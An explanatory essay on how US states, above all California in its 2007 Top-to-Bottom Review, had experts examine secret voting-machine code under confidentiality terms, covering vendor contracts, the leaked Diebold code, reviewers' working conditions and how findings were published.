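# Voting-system source code reviews under nondisclosure agreements, and what they offer the review of AI evaluations

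## Why were experts asked to review secret voting software?

In a voting-system source code review, computer security experts read the text of the programs that run voting machines and look for flaws. In the 2000s, several American states commissioned such reviews of software that its makers kept secret. The reviewers accepted confidentiality terms, often in a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars a person from revealing specified confidential information. The states then published much of what the reviewers found. California's Top-to-Bottom Review of 2007 is the fullest example.

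Outside reviewers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a comparable position. AI developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, and withhold part of the results from the public. Five questions describe any such arrangement: who commissions the review, what compels the owner to give access, who decides what the reviewers publish, what they may withhold and on what ground, and by what date the findings must appear.

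### The machines and their code

A voting system of that period could include several kinds of equipment. A touchscreen machine, or direct recording electronic (DRE) machine, displays the ballot and stores the vote in its own memory. An optical scanner reads paper ballots on which voters have filled in bubbles. A central computer adds up the totals from the polling places.

*Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) traces the spread of touchscreens to the 2000 presidential vote in Florida, which discredited punch cards. Federal money to replace the old equipment followed. Most of the new touchscreens kept no paper ballot, so the result depended entirely on the software in the terminal, and officials had nothing else to recount if that software miscounted.

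Programmers write software as source code, which trained people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into the ones and zeros that the machine runs. Voters and most election officials had only the compiled form. In a 2006 book, excerpted by the bookseller Powell's, Johns Hopkins University computer scientist Aviel Rubin compares the vendors' attitude to Coca-Cola's care for its recipe. He writes that outsiders could examine voting source code only under "ironclad nondisclosure agreements", and that very few people even inside the companies had access to it.

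### Two grounds for secrecy

Vendors had two reasons to keep the code secret. The first was commercial, because a rival who could read the code might copy it, and the law protects commercially valuable information as a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret. The second was security, because some details would help a person attack an election, whether or not they had commercial value.

The information a vendor hides from competitors can be very different from the information that would help an attacker. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes a 2001 contract in which Alaska and the vendor Diebold agreed that unit prices were a trade secret. Prices may interest a competitor but are useless to someone who wants to alter votes. An encryption key, by contrast, has no value to a rival but might be useful to a dishonest poll worker.

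Source code contains both sorts of information, so a vendor can refuse to show it without saying which sort it is protecting. The difference matters to a reviewer because describing a flaw without printing the code gives a competitor very little, but it may help an attacker a great deal until the vendor has repaired the machines.

Kohno and colleagues reject the security argument for secrecy almost entirely. They call such secrecy "security through obscurity" and write that their profession universally considers it inadequate protection. Their own evidence is a little more mixed. They show that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even the most serious outsider attacks without the source code, but they concede that forging an administrator's card is easiest for someone who knows the code or can handle a genuine card. Secrecy therefore had some value against attackers, though far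 less than vendors claimed, and it also kept the flaws from people who would have reported them.

### Certification behind closed doors

Certification is a state's legal approval of a voting system for use in elections. Before 2007, it relied on tests by laboratories called independent testing authorities. One of them, Wyle Labs, checked whether machines met the Federal Election Commission's guidelines. According to Kohno and colleagues, officials certified paperless systems without any public release of the analyses behind the decision or of the source code that would have let others repeat them.

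For that reason, it is hard to tell how deep the tests went. In the code they studied, Kohno and colleagues found one trace of outside review, a programmer's note about restructuring some code "to meet Wyle requirements". The change concerned programming style. A draft federal standard also required each machine to keep a running total of every vote ever cast on it. The program kept this total in an ordinary file that anyone with access could edit, which Kohno and colleagues believed violated the requirement. The laboratory may have missed the problem, seen and accepted it, or never tested that version, and no outsider could find out which without the laboratory's report.

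### What the purchase contracts allowed

An election office's purchase contract could restrict what it learned about its voting software and what it told the public. Hall published the first substantive study of these contracts in 2007. He collected 55 contracts between vendors and state or local election offices, searched them for terms such as "confidential", "trade secret", "source code" and "benchmark", and compared the passages by vendor and date. He used whatever contracts he could get, many from advocacy groups and a California state board, and he stresses that the sample is not representative. It shows which restrictions existed, but it can't be used to estimate how common they were across the country.

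Some contracts went well beyond restricting copying. They barred analysis of the system, or its use on other hardware or outside the buyer's jurisdiction, which could rule out laboratory examination. Contracts with the vendor Hart forbade customers to publish the results of benchmark tests on any of its software, without defining "benchmark test". Most contracts in the sample let officials use confidential material internally to run elections. But Hall argues that many election offices had nobody on staff who could analyse this material, so a ban on showing it to outsiders could amount to a ban on analysis.

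Other clauses restricted what the parties could say about the contract itself. San Bernardino County and the vendor Sequoia agreed in 2003 that neither would issue a news release or public announcement about their contract without written approval from both. Two contracts with Election Systems & Software, in different states, made their own terms confidential. A California board refused to give Hall two exhibits from Solano County's contract with Diebold because they were labeled "Confidential Trade Secret Information". Some contracts capped damages for most failures but not for breaches of confidentiality, and Hall expected officials to withhold more than they had to for fear of those damages.

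Source code was usually out of reach for a county. Many buyers required the vendor to deposit a copy with an escrow agent, a third party who would release it if the vendor went bankrupt or stopped supporting the product. States with more bargaining power got further:

| Buyer | What the contract allowed |
|---|---|
| Ohio | Release of the code from escrow for temporary audits and tests, or if the vendor failed to correct a bug |
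| Michigan, 2004 | The state or its agent could obtain Diebold's software to analyse and test it |
| Utah, 2006 | Diebold would cooperate with an independent security review by a third party acceptable to the state |
| Alameda County, California | A review of Sequoia's code after an unexplained discrepancy in votes, if a court or the Secretary of State called for one |

Alameda was the only smaller jurisdiction Hall knew of with such a right. The county and the vendor both had to accept the reviewer, who also had to sign a Sequoia confidentiality agreement. None of these clauses, as Hall quotes them, settles what a reviewer may publish.

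### The Diebold code of 2003

The first detailed public analysis of a major vendor's code came about by accident. In February 2003, the activist Bev Harris reported in Scoop's *U.S. Election Integrity Flaw Discovered At Diebold* that Diebold had left thousands of files on an internet server where anonymous users could download them. The news article *New Security Woes for E-Vote Firm* quotes a Diebold spokesman calling the public availability of the source code "an oversight". Copies soon appeared on a website in New Zealand.

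In July 2003 David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford, telephoned Rubin about the files. Rubin began work with two doctoral students, Tadayoshi Kohno and Adam Stubblefield, and Dan Wallach of Rice University joined them. None of them had signed anything, so they were constrained only by the general law. Rubin describes how they took advice from Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The documentation was password-protected, and she told them to leave it alone even though the passwords were easy to find online. But she thought Diebold could hardly claim the code as a trade secret, because it had been online for months and the company had not tried to have it removed, and the university's lawyers agreed.

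Nobody had commissioned the study, and nobody could compel Diebold to answer questions or supply the missing parts. The authors alone decided what to publish and when. Their report appeared on July 23, within weeks of Dill's call.

They had 49,609 lines of code for Diebold's AccuVote-TS touchscreen terminal, in a version dated April 2002. Diebold was then the second-largest vendor of electronic voting machines, with systems in 37 states. The authors did not have the code for Diebold's central counting computer, so they could not tell what checks it made on the totals it received.

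Voters could exploit some of the flaws without inside help. A poll worker gave each voter a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip. The terminal checked that the card was active, showed the ballot, recorded the vote and then rewrote a value on the card to cancel the card. The system did not use cryptography to verify that a card was genuine, so a voter could vote repeatedly with a homemade card programmed to ignore the cancellation. Officials might notice that there were more votes than voters, but they would have no way to tell the false votes from the real ones.

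Insiders could do more. The terminal encrypted stored votes with a single key that programmers had written into the source code and had not changed since at least December 1998. Anyone who extracted the key from a copy of the program and had access to the stored records could rewrite votes without leaving evidence. The terminal also saved votes in the order in which people cast them, so a poll worker who noted the order of voters could later match names to votes. The file that defined the ballot had no protection. Because the results file identified candidates only by number, an attacker who edited the ballot file to swap two names on the screen would also swap their vote totals.

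The authors found no glaring buffer overflows, a common programming error that attackers exploit, and noted that the programmers had tried to avoid them. But they saw almost no sign that anyone checked a programmer's changes before they went into the product, and they concluded that the system was unsuitable for a general election.

Diebold's *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) followed two days later. The company objected that the researchers knew little about how elections work and had analysed an earlier version of the software, on an ordinary personal computer with an operating system it was not designed for. It said that real terminals had no continuous internet connection, no standard keyboard and a locked memory card, which carried the official totals. Terminals sent only unofficial totals by modem. Testing authorities, observers and poll workers, it argued, would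 all hinder an attacker.

Some of these objections were fair. Code does not show how a county guards its machines, and a false total sent by modem would indeed conflict with the total on the memory card. But the objections did not refute the main findings. The smartcard weakness was in the exchange between card and terminal, so it did not depend on which computer ran the terminal software. Diebold said nobody could tap the built-in card reader, but the paper describes another method, in which a voter hands back a fake card that records how the poll worker reprograms it. An attacker with access to the memory card could also change the official result itself.

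Diebold and its critics disputed whether the code had ever counted real votes. Wired News first reported that a company spokesman had confirmed its use in the November 2002 elections, then corrected the story. According to the corrected text, which Harris reproduces in *Diebold GA Position Reversed Again* (2003), Diebold could not determine whether the lines that worried Rubin had run on machines in the field. A year later, another spokesman said in UPI's *Diebold strikes back on 'bug' report* (2004) that the code "was never run in an election". Harris, who was campaigning against the machines, answered that the version numbers in the leaked files matched those of certified software. The match suggests that the code was used but does not prove it, and Diebold and its customers held the records that could have settled the question.

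In its *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere* (2003), Diebold also complained, with some justification, that Rubin had held a financial interest and an advisory post at VoteHere, a competitor, while he worked on the study. These ties don't make the flaws less real. But a body that appoints reviewers can ask about such ties at the start, and this study had no such body.

The best reply to the "old version" objection came from firms with authorised access to Diebold's system: SAIC and RABA, hired by Maryland, and Compuware, hired by Ohio. Kohno and colleagues report in the 2004 edition of their paper that these firms' analyses supported their findings and showed that many of the flaws persisted in recent versions, including the machines Maryland had just bought. RABA also ran a red team test, an authorised attempt to defeat the system, in a mock election. Its testers altered smartcards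 so that a voter could vote more than once, and reordered a ballot so that people voted for the wrong candidate.

Diebold responded quite differently to this work. In a December 2003 statement carried by the Politech mailing list, the company called the Ohio analysis "very comprehensive" and promised quick modifications, though it acknowledged that the findings resembled Maryland's (Diebold, 2003). It was addressing a state that might buy its machines, which probably explains much of the change in tone.

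Even when reviewers had authorised access, the public could not always read their results. In 2006, Rubin and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted that nobody outside SAIC and the Maryland government had seen the unredacted SAIC report. When another researcher reported a serious new flaw in Diebold's machines that March, Rubin and Felten could not tell whether SAIC had found it more than two years earlier.

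So the experts who were free to speak had only leaked material, while the laboratories and contractors with proper access published little or let their clients decide what to publish. A state could arrange for experts to have access and also report publicly, because vendors needed its certification to sell there. California commissioned a review of one Diebold component, AccuBasic, in 2006. In 2007 it set out to have academic experts read the code of whole voting systems under confidentiality terms and report to the public.

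## How did California get the code, and on what terms did reviewers see it?

During her 2006 campaign for California Secretary of State, Debra Bowen promised to revisit the voting systems the state had approved. She announced the Top-to-Bottom Review at her inauguration on January 8, 2007. A California rule already let her demand the code, and vendors who withheld it faced a penalty, so she didn't need a new law or the vendors' goodwill.

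### The power to demand the code

Bowen, the California Secretary of State, later set out the legal basis in a January 2008 order, *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*. Section 19201 of the state's Elections Code bars the use of any voting system without the Secretary's approval. Section 19222 requires the Secretary to review approved systems periodically to determine whether they are "defective, obsolete, or otherwise unacceptable", and allows her to withdraw approval from any that are.

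According to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), many vendors had also signed agreements with Bowen's predecessor as a condition of certification. Like the law, these agreements allowed the state to review a system at any time and charge the vendor for the work.

On March 22, Bowen published draft criteria for comment. The criteria relied partly on standards that no law explicitly required vendors to meet, and her office dropped those standards after receiving comments. On March 26 she wrote to Election Systems & Software (ES&S), one of the four vendors whose systems she planned to review. ES&S had thirty days to supply a working version of its system, the source code for all the software in it, and payment for the reasonable costs of reviewing that code. *Questions persist about California vote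 system review* (Zambon, 2007) reports that the other vendors learned of the review the same day and also had thirty days.

The May FAQ warned that if a vendor refused, the Secretary could immediately start to decertify its system, which put the vendor's market in the state at risk. A vendor could avoid a review of an old system by replacing it, but only if the new one had federal approval and reached the state by July 1. Otherwise, the Secretary might restrict the old system instead of banning it, perhaps by limiting touchscreens to voters with disabilities and requiring officials to check every electronic vote against the paper record by hand. According to notes of a conference call between state staff and county clerks, kept by the clerks' association, CACEO, vendors who would not have a newly qualified system by July 1 "must submit their old system".

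The threat was credible because California was a large market, with about $450 million spent or set aside for new voting equipment over several years. But decertification would also hurt counties, so a vendor could reasonably doubt that the state would carry out the threat. San Mateo County's election manager told Zambon that without its Hart machines the county would have to count paper ballots by hand and could not finish within the 28 days the law allowed.

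A vendor could shorten the review by delaying the release of its code, because the review had a fixed end date. California had moved its presidential primary to February 5, 2008, and Bowen had to give counties at least six months' notice before barring a system from an election. Blaze (2007), a computer scientist who led one of the review teams, wrote on August 2 that the law required Bowen's decision by the next day.

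### Who paid

The state estimated the total cost at $1.8 million, including $760,000 in federal money under the Help America Vote Act, the 2002 law that paid for much of the new voting equipment. Officials expected each system to cost about $262,000, split equally between the vendor and the federal allocation, and they left open the use of more federal money the following year. Under that plan vendors would pay about half the cost, slightly less than Zambon reports when he says they would pay most of it.

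These estimates date from May, when the state still expected to review more systems than it did, so the final bill may have been lower. The exact share vendors paid probably mattered less for the reviewers' independence than how the payment was arranged. Vendors paid because the state required it, and they did not hire the reviewers.

### Why the university mattered

Bowen's office did not have a laboratory that could examine several large voting systems at once. Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review* describes an interagency agreement between the office and the University of California, under which the university would assemble the teams. It could draw on its own campuses, other universities and private companies. For example, *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) came out of Berkeley under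 the state contract, but its four authors belonged to Stanford, Rice, the University of California, San Diego, and a private security firm.

Two computer science professors, Matt Bishop of UC Davis and David Wagner of UC Berkeley, ran the project as principal investigators and selected and supervised the experts. Bishop led the red teams and the accessibility study, and Wagner led the source code and document reviews, as Wagner explains in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*. Blaze writes in *California Voting Systems Review* that the two recruited him.

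In the statewide review, vendors owed the code to the Secretary of State, and the reviewers worked for her through the university, so they did not have to bargain with vendors for access. Vendors could complain about the choice of experts but could not veto it. Purchase contracts, by contrast, often restricted testing, as Hall found, and even Alameda County's right to a code review depended on Sequoia accepting the reviewer.

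The contract also made the reviewers somewhat independent of Bowen, who had ordered the work. She had campaigned on stricter oversight of voting systems, so findings from her own staff would have been easy to dismiss as partisan. Her spokeswoman, Nicole Winger, told Zambon that neither Bowen's staff nor county officials took part in the review. That was true of the technical work, but Bowen's office had set the review's scope and timetable, and Bowen would decide how to act on the results.

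### Who promised confidentiality to whom

The code passed from the vendor to the state and then to the reviewers. Both steps involved confidentiality terms, though the surviving account is uneven.

The clearest text on the first step is a condition in Bowen's 2008 order on the ES&S system. The vendor must supply its code within 30 days of a demand if the Secretary first commits in writing to keep it confidential and protect the vendor's proprietary interests. The Secretary alone sets the terms of that commitment, after consulting the vendor. Bowen imposed this condition after the main review had ended, so it does not establish what the state promised each vendor in the spring of 2007.

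According to the state's FAQ, each reviewer had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and county representatives who wished to watch parts of the work had to sign the same one. The FAQ does not identify the other party, so it is unclear whether reviewers owed confidentiality to the state, the university, the vendor or some combination of them. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because a vendor that is a party to the agreement may be able to sue a reviewer directly.

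The university's contract barred reviewers from discussing the process or the findings with outsiders for a limited period. Bishop's *Security Plan for Red Team Testing* (2007), which also bound them, quotes that clause, adds rules for handling material, and ends with a signature line for each participant.

Bishop separated two kinds of protected information. "Proprietary" material was anything the vendor and the Secretary of State agreed was proprietary, such as source code, so a vendor could not make something proprietary just by labeling it that way. "Sensitive" material concerned the attacks, the testing and the reports about it. This is close to the distinction between trade secrets and details useful to an attacker, and it gave the reviewers a separate reason to guard their own notes.

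### The reviewers and their critics

The California Secretary of State's rosters for the document, source code and red teams list 39 people. Wagner's slides list three more red team members, for a total of 42 researchers, not counting Bishop or the accessibility experts. The state planned to mix people who knew voting technology with security experts who had never worked on it.

Several of them had already worked on voting technology. Dan Wallach had helped write the 2003 study of Diebold's leaked code. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, who had collected the vendors' contracts, joined the document team for Sequoia. Wagner was a founding member of ACCURATE, a federally funded research center for voting technology. The state's list of red team members in May included Harri Hursti, an independent security consultant, and Mark McLarnon, a co-author of RABA's Diebold study for Maryland, but neither is on the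 final roster.

On June 14, the California State Association of Counties wrote to Bowen to object that the review included consultants who had expressed strong opinions on voting technology, that it had no final standards or published regulations, and that Bowen had not taken account of the counties' advice. Conny McCormack, the Los Angeles County clerk, said that the reviewers' backgrounds "should be disclosed because every single person is a product of their background". A Sequoia spokeswoman had hoped that the reviewers would be evenly split between critics of electronic voting and industry experts.

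The state had posted the reviewers' biographies on its website, which answered McCormack's demand for disclosure. Winger attributed much of the criticism to the review's independence. On the missing standards, Bowen said she had asked the experts to create the "measuring sticks" and to tell her which threats were greatest. None of this addressed Sequoia's point about balance. Splitting the panel evenly between critics and industry would have brought in experts with financial ties to the products under review. But an expert's earlier opinions matter more when most readers can't see the code and must rely partly on the expert's judgment. California dealt with this by publishing the reviewers' backgrounds, and did not try to find experts without opinions.

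### Inside the secure rooms

*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) gives the most detailed account of the reviewers' working conditions. The team read Sequoia's code in a room on the Berkeley campus with a monitored alarm, a safe and special locks that the building's master key did not open. They kept the code on external drives, which they locked in the safe whenever the room was empty. The Secretary of State supplied the computers, which were connected to each other inside the room but not to the internet or the campus network. Once the work began, nobody outside the project could enter, including cleaners and maintenance staff.

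The team started on May 31 and received the code on June 7. It delivered its report on July 20 and destroyed all the proprietary material it had been given. The eight authors had the code for just over six weeks. Reviewers assigned to Hart's system helped them in the first weeks, perhaps because they were still waiting for Hart's code, which McCormack says the company did not send until June 15.

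The red teams worked under similar rules at the Secretary of State's offices in Sacramento, where the voting machines were. Bishop's plan used colored tags to sort their equipment. Red computers could hold source code, vendor documents and draft reports, and they connected only to an internal network. Green computers could reach the internet but could not hold that material. Blue disks and memory sticks carried files from green computers to red ones, and testers had to securely wipe them before using them on a green computer again.

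Participants could discuss confidential matters by encrypted email or telephone, but they could not email details of an attack or a vulnerability, even in encrypted form. The state wanted the red teams and the code readers to follow up each other's discoveries, and this rule meant they had to hold their most important conversations by telephone or in person. At the end, the teams were to copy the reports and data to disks for the Secretary of State and erase everything else, which would leave the researchers with no copies they could use to defend or extend their findings later.

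Bowen tried to let people watch the work without exposing the code. Zambon describes an observation room in Sacramento where up to 40 visitors could watch the red team through four cameras with the sound muted. The team's equipment stayed in a locked cage after hours, and even Bowen needed an escort to enter the workspace. Visitors could confirm that testing was taking place, but they could hardly judge its quality. Red team testing lasted about three weeks. It began on June 26 and, according to CACEO's (2007) notes of a call with county officials, had largely finished by the week of July 18.

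### What the access did not include

The Sequoia code ran to more than 800,000 lines. Blaze and colleagues estimate that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour. At that rate, reading all the code would take over 8,000 hours, which they reckoned was more than a year's work for the team. They therefore concentrated on the parts most likely to affect security. Once they had strong evidence that one part was open to a certain kind of tampering, they moved on to another. They warned that a review like this was particularly unlikely to find a back door that a programmer had deliberately hidden.

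The code readers also had very limited access to voting machines, because the sample machines were in Sacramento and the red team had first use of them. A code reader at Berkeley who suspected that a certain input would crash a machine often could not try it.

The team also lacked a full build environment, the compilers, settings and supporting files needed to turn source code into a working program. It therefore could not compile Sequoia's code and show that the result matched the compiled programs it had received for parts of the system. Checking that the code matched the software in California's machines was also outside the scope of the review. The findings apply to the code that the team received, and connecting that code to an actual election depends on the records of the vendor, the state and the testing laboratories.

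The reviewers had operators' manuals but little information about how counties used the machines, and they were told that county practice was outside their scope. Under these 2007 terms, they could only partly answer Diebold's 2003 objection about local safeguards.

### The vendor that delivered late

ES&S tested the limits of the state's power. The City and County of Los Angeles used the company's InkaVote Plus system. Voters marked a paper ballot, and a machine at the polling place warned them if they had left it blank or chosen too many candidates. An audio unit helped blind voters mark a ballot. Los Angeles counted the votes centrally on other equipment. County staff had asked the county's board to approve up to $45,184,766 for the InkaVote Plus contract.

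The thirty days Bowen gave ES&S in March ran out in late April. On May 7 she set a new deadline of May 11, and she made further demands on June 8 and June 15. ES&S agreed to take part on June 25 and completed its delivery the next day. By then the review had been under way for almost four weeks.

A few days before the delivery, Bowen's office had begun seeking access to the copy of the InkaVote code held in escrow. California requires vendors to place their source code in escrow, and the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* lists protecting the integrity of elections among the reasons. Lowell Finley, Bowen's deputy, then said that the escrow code differed from the code the state had certified in 2006, which might violate state law. ES&S blamed a typographical error, and McCormack complained that Finley had gone to the press without first asking for an explanation.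 Whoever was right, the dispute showed that an escrow copy is a useful fallback for reviewers only if somebody has checked that it is the certified version.

On July 5, Finley told ES&S that the university's review would not include its system. Winger accused the company of an "attempt to run out the clock". McCormack called this a double standard, because Diebold and Hart had also missed the deadline, without penalty. She had a point, since by her account Diebold sent its code on June 8 and Hart on June 15, many weeks late, and the state had not announced how much delay it would tolerate. But Diebold and Hart both left the reviewers at least five weeks, while ES&S left fewer than four, and by then every team already had a system to examine.

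The other three vendors' systems went through the review by July 20. On August 3, Bowen withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus on two grounds. By preventing a periodic review, ES&S had made the system "unacceptable" under section 19222, whatever the quality of its code. The company had also broken the conditions of its 2006 approval. The first ground matters more for other reviews, because it meant the state did not have to prove a flaw in software it had been unable to examine.

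The system still needed a review before Los Angeles could use it in February, but the university teams had disbanded. The state hired a consultancy, Freeman, Craft & McGregor Group, which passed the source code review and the red team test to atsec, a commercial security laboratory in Texas. According to atsec's *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007), two reviewers worked on the code for 12 days in October. They were asked to concentrate, where possible, on the functions that Los Angeles used. They had better evidence than the Sequoia team that their copy of the code was authentic, because they could trace it from the federal testing laboratory through the Secretary of State's office, and digital fingerprints confirmed that nobody had altered it on the way.

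The reviewers reported serious design flaws. After a public hearing in November, Bowen approved the system again on January 2, 2008, about a month before the primary, but only for checking ballots and printing them for voters who used the audio unit. She attached a long list of security conditions, including the 30-day duty to hand over code on demand.

ES&S was still reviewed after its delay, but its source code review was much smaller than Sequoia's, and the reviewed system was back in use for the election that had set the timetable. The state's May list of systems to be tested also included the company's Unity optical scan system with the AutoMARK ballot-marking device, but the state's published index of the review contains no report on it.

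## Who decided what could be published?

The teams that had read the source code finished their reports on July 20, 2007, two weeks before Bowen's deadline. No single party controlled what the public would see. The reviewers wrote the text and moved proprietary details into a private annex. Bowen chose the release date, subject to a time limit in the state's contract with the university. The vendors appear to have had no say over the drafts and relied mainly on trade secret law.

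### A silence with an end date

Bishop's *Security Plan for Red Team Testing* quotes the publication clause of the May 2007 contract between the state and the Regents, the university's governing board. For 45 days after the final report reached the Secretary of State, no reviewer could release it, share a draft, or comment to outsiders on the review's findings, progress or procedures. If she published the report sooner, the ban ended that day. The clause covered all reviewers, including the principal investigators and accessibility experts.

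The 45 days for a report delivered on July 20 ended on September 3. Bowen could delay the reviewers, but she would have gained little by withholding an unwelcome report, because they could have started describing their findings a few weeks later. Maryland, by contrast, had released SAIC's 2003 report on Diebold's machines only in redacted form.

The clause lifted only the ban it had imposed. Each reviewer had also signed an NDA, and trade secret law applied even without a contract. A reviewer could therefore have described a flaw in September, but could not safely have published the vendor's code.

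The wording also left it unclear when reviewers could speak if the state cancelled the work before there was a report, because the 45 days began when the final report arrived. The end date had no connection with the election calendar. Bowen had to decide by August 3, a month before the ban would expire, and the clause allowed her to decide while the reports were secret and the reviewers could not speak. Once free to speak in September, the red teams might have had to do so from memory, because Bishop's plan left them no copies of their work.

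The reviewers seem to have expected publication from the start. As the work began, Blaze wrote on his blog that the final report should appear by late summer or early fall and that he could not discuss the project until then. His part in the review was public, and so were the rules he worked under. The California Secretary of State's index of the review includes the contract and the security plans for the source code, red team and document reviews.

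### Who could change the text

Bowen, the California Secretary of State, saw the findings before the public did. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007) said that each team would prepare a draft report for the Secretary "to review and evaluate". This wording leaves unclear whether she could ask for changes or would only use the draft to start judging the systems.

Vendors do not appear to have had prepublication review, meaning a chance to read a draft and then comment on it, redact it or block its publication. The state's FAQ mentions only the Secretary as a recipient of drafts. A reviewer who sent a draft to Sequoia would also have broken the contract's ban on releasing drafts to third parties. That ban did not bind the state, so Bowen's office could have shown a vendor the report in advance, but neither the FAQ nor the clause Bishop quotes gives vendors the right to ask for this.

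The vendors' protection came from the law. Bowen's office said in the FAQ that the Secretary could not release proprietary material or trade secrets. The office gave this as the reason the public could not watch much of the testing, but the same restriction would have applied to the reports. Under Bishop's plan, a vendor could not decide by itself that more material was proprietary, though it might still have gone to court if it thought the state had published a trade secret.

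The FAQ also mentions that during the review the Secretary could ask team members to repeat a discovery in public. People could then have watched an attack succeed without seeing the vendor's code.

Bowen was probably a greater risk to the reports' independence than the vendors were. Harsh findings suited her campaign promises, and an editor can make a report harsher by cutting its caveats. The published Sequoia report does not appear to have been edited that way. Blaze and colleagues devote more than two pages to the limits of their work. They write that the problems they found "might or might not be relevant" to a particular county, depending on its practices, and that the opinions in the report are solely their own. This is only indirect evidence of independence, because the report is dated July 20 and might not show changes the state requested later.

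### The public report and the private annex

Blaze and colleagues placed a numbered marker in the public report wherever they left out a proprietary detail of Sequoia's code, such as a file name, function name or line number. A separate annex gives the missing details under the same numbers. The authors made these omissions themselves as they wrote. When an official blacks out a finished report, readers often can't tell whether the missing words were a line number or the main conclusion.

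A finding about WinEDS, Sequoia's central election software, shows how this worked. WinEDS ran on computers at county election offices, where staff used it to define contests, lay out ballots and collect results. It stored all this information in a database. Each staff member had an account with limited rights. For example, one person might be allowed to edit the list of candidates, while another could only view the totals.

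Whenever an administrator created a WinEDS account, the program also created a matching account on the database. This second account had the same username and full administrator rights. Its password was the user's WinEDS password followed by a few extra characters that were the same for every user in every installation. Anyone who had a WinEDS account and knew the extra characters could bypass the account's limits by logging into the database directly, and could then change anything in it.

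The public report contains all of this. It also describes how the reviewers confirmed the flaw. They found the cause in the code, then used the extra characters to log directly into the database of a WinEDS system that Sequoia had installed at the Secretary of State's office. On their own copy of WinEDS, they used a database tool to check that the accounts had administrator rights. The finding has three markers:

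| Marker | What the public report explains | What the annex probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | WinEDS adds a short, fixed suffix to each password | The suffix itself, or the place where the code defines it |
| 6 | A function with a name that suggests encryption only attaches the suffix | The function's name and location |
| 7 | WinEDS calls this function when a user logs in | The part of the login code that calls it |

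A programmer with the annex and the code could go straight to the faulty lines. Readers of the public report can understand what is wrong, how serious it is and why the reviewers believed it, but they can't see the lines. The explanation of the markers doesn't name who would receive the annex. The state received the team's report, so it presumably had the annex too, and Sequoia would have needed at least the locations to make repairs.

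The reviewers did not have to omit much. The twelve weaknesses in WinEDS that they list before the first one about a specialised kind of text-handling error contain only thirteen markers, and six of the twelve have none. The reviewers had often confirmed these flaws by running the program, so they could describe what they did and what happened without referring to the code. For instance, they changed a message from WinEDS to the database as it crossed their network, which showed that WinEDS did not encrypt these messages. They typed "orange" as a candidate's last name, and the database stored "purple".

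Other findings depended on the code, but the reviewers could still explain the logic in ordinary language. When an administrator with the username "sa" changed their password, WinEDS reported that the change had succeeded and then rejected the new password. The login routine checked whether the *username* was "sa" to decide whether to add the suffix, but the routine for changing passwords checked the *password* instead. A reader can follow this mistake without the two line numbers that the markers conceal.

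The password suffix was useful only to someone who wanted to enter the database, not to a competitor, so it was not clearly proprietary information. Blaze and colleagues call their annex "proprietary", but here they were also protecting security-sensitive information. The state's index lists a statement by Wagner on the "Protection of Security-Sensitive Information" at the head of the source code reports, so the project recognised this as a separate reason for secrecy.

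Wagner later used the same flaw as an example in slides for a panel of reviewers. He wrote that Sequoia had invented its own way to encrypt passwords, which turned "sekret" into "sekretXYZ". A footnote explained that he had hidden the real letters for "security" (the quotation marks are his). The public report had left the suffix out, while Wagner replaced it with a false one. Readers of either version could see that Sequoia's "encryption" left the original password in plain view.

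His quotation marks suggest that he doubted whether hiding the letters protected much, and the public report gives good reason for that doubt. The suffix was short enough to guess by trying every combination. It was also in the program files on every WinEDS workstation. A free tool could reveal it in a password box, and WinEDS displayed it on screen when an administrator reset a password. Leaving it out may have stopped a casual reader from trying the attack, but a determined county employee could have recovered it.

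Wagner was less careful with Diebold. His slides give one of the company's real passwords, "diebold", and print three lines of code under the company's name. The first line reserves space for a single character and the second writes an entire file name into it, a mistake that a programmer can see at once. Wagner doesn't explain in the slides why he could show these lines when the Sequoia team withheld even the names of functions. An attacker would probably have tried "diebold" early anyway, and three lines would have no commercial value to a competitor. The choice may have depended on whether a detail could do harm, with no fixed rule against quoting code.

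### From delivery to decision

On July 18, Bowen's office told county officials that the principal investigators were writing their reports, according to CACEO's notes. Inguva and colleagues dated their report on Hart's code July 20, as Blaze and colleagues did for Sequoia's. The state then published the results in stages:

| Date in 2007 | Event | Days after July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, July 27 | The state publishes the red team reports | 7 |
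| Monday, July 30 | Bowen holds a public hearing | 10 |
| Thursday, August 2 | The state publishes the three source code reports | 13 |
| Friday, August 3 | Bowen announces her decision | 14 |
| After August 2 | The state publishes the document review reports | Unknown |

Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review* noted that the first release contained only "some" of the findings. Lawrence reported for the Associated Press that Bowen made her announcement minutes before midnight on August 3, just inside her deadline. Wagner's slides date the new conditions to August 6, the following Monday, but the state's own index also gives August 3.

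The red team reports came out first, which is a little surprising because they consisted largely of material that Bishop's security plan classed as "sensitive". The plan controlled how people handled that material during the work, but it evidently did not prevent the state from publishing it afterwards. The source code reports, which drew directly on the vendors' secret programs, came out nearly a week later.

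The order of release affected the argument over the results. A red team report could show that testers had broken into a system, but critics could easily reply that the testers had unrealistic advantages. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, calls this criticism unfair and writes that the source code reports answered much of it. They showed that the attacks had worked because the systems' own security mechanisms were faulty. But these reports were still secret when the criticism began, and Blaze writes that he could not comment on the review until they came out. For six days, vendors could attack the red team's findings while the people who had read the code could not reply.

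The hearing took place during those six days, when witnesses had not yet seen the source code reports, which contained the best evidence for why the attacks worked. Bowen's office had promised in the FAQ to hold a hearing and invite comments on the results before she made a final decision, but anyone who wanted to respond to those reports had about a day to do so. By August 2, Blaze counted more than 300 pages of published material, and the document reviews had still not appeared.

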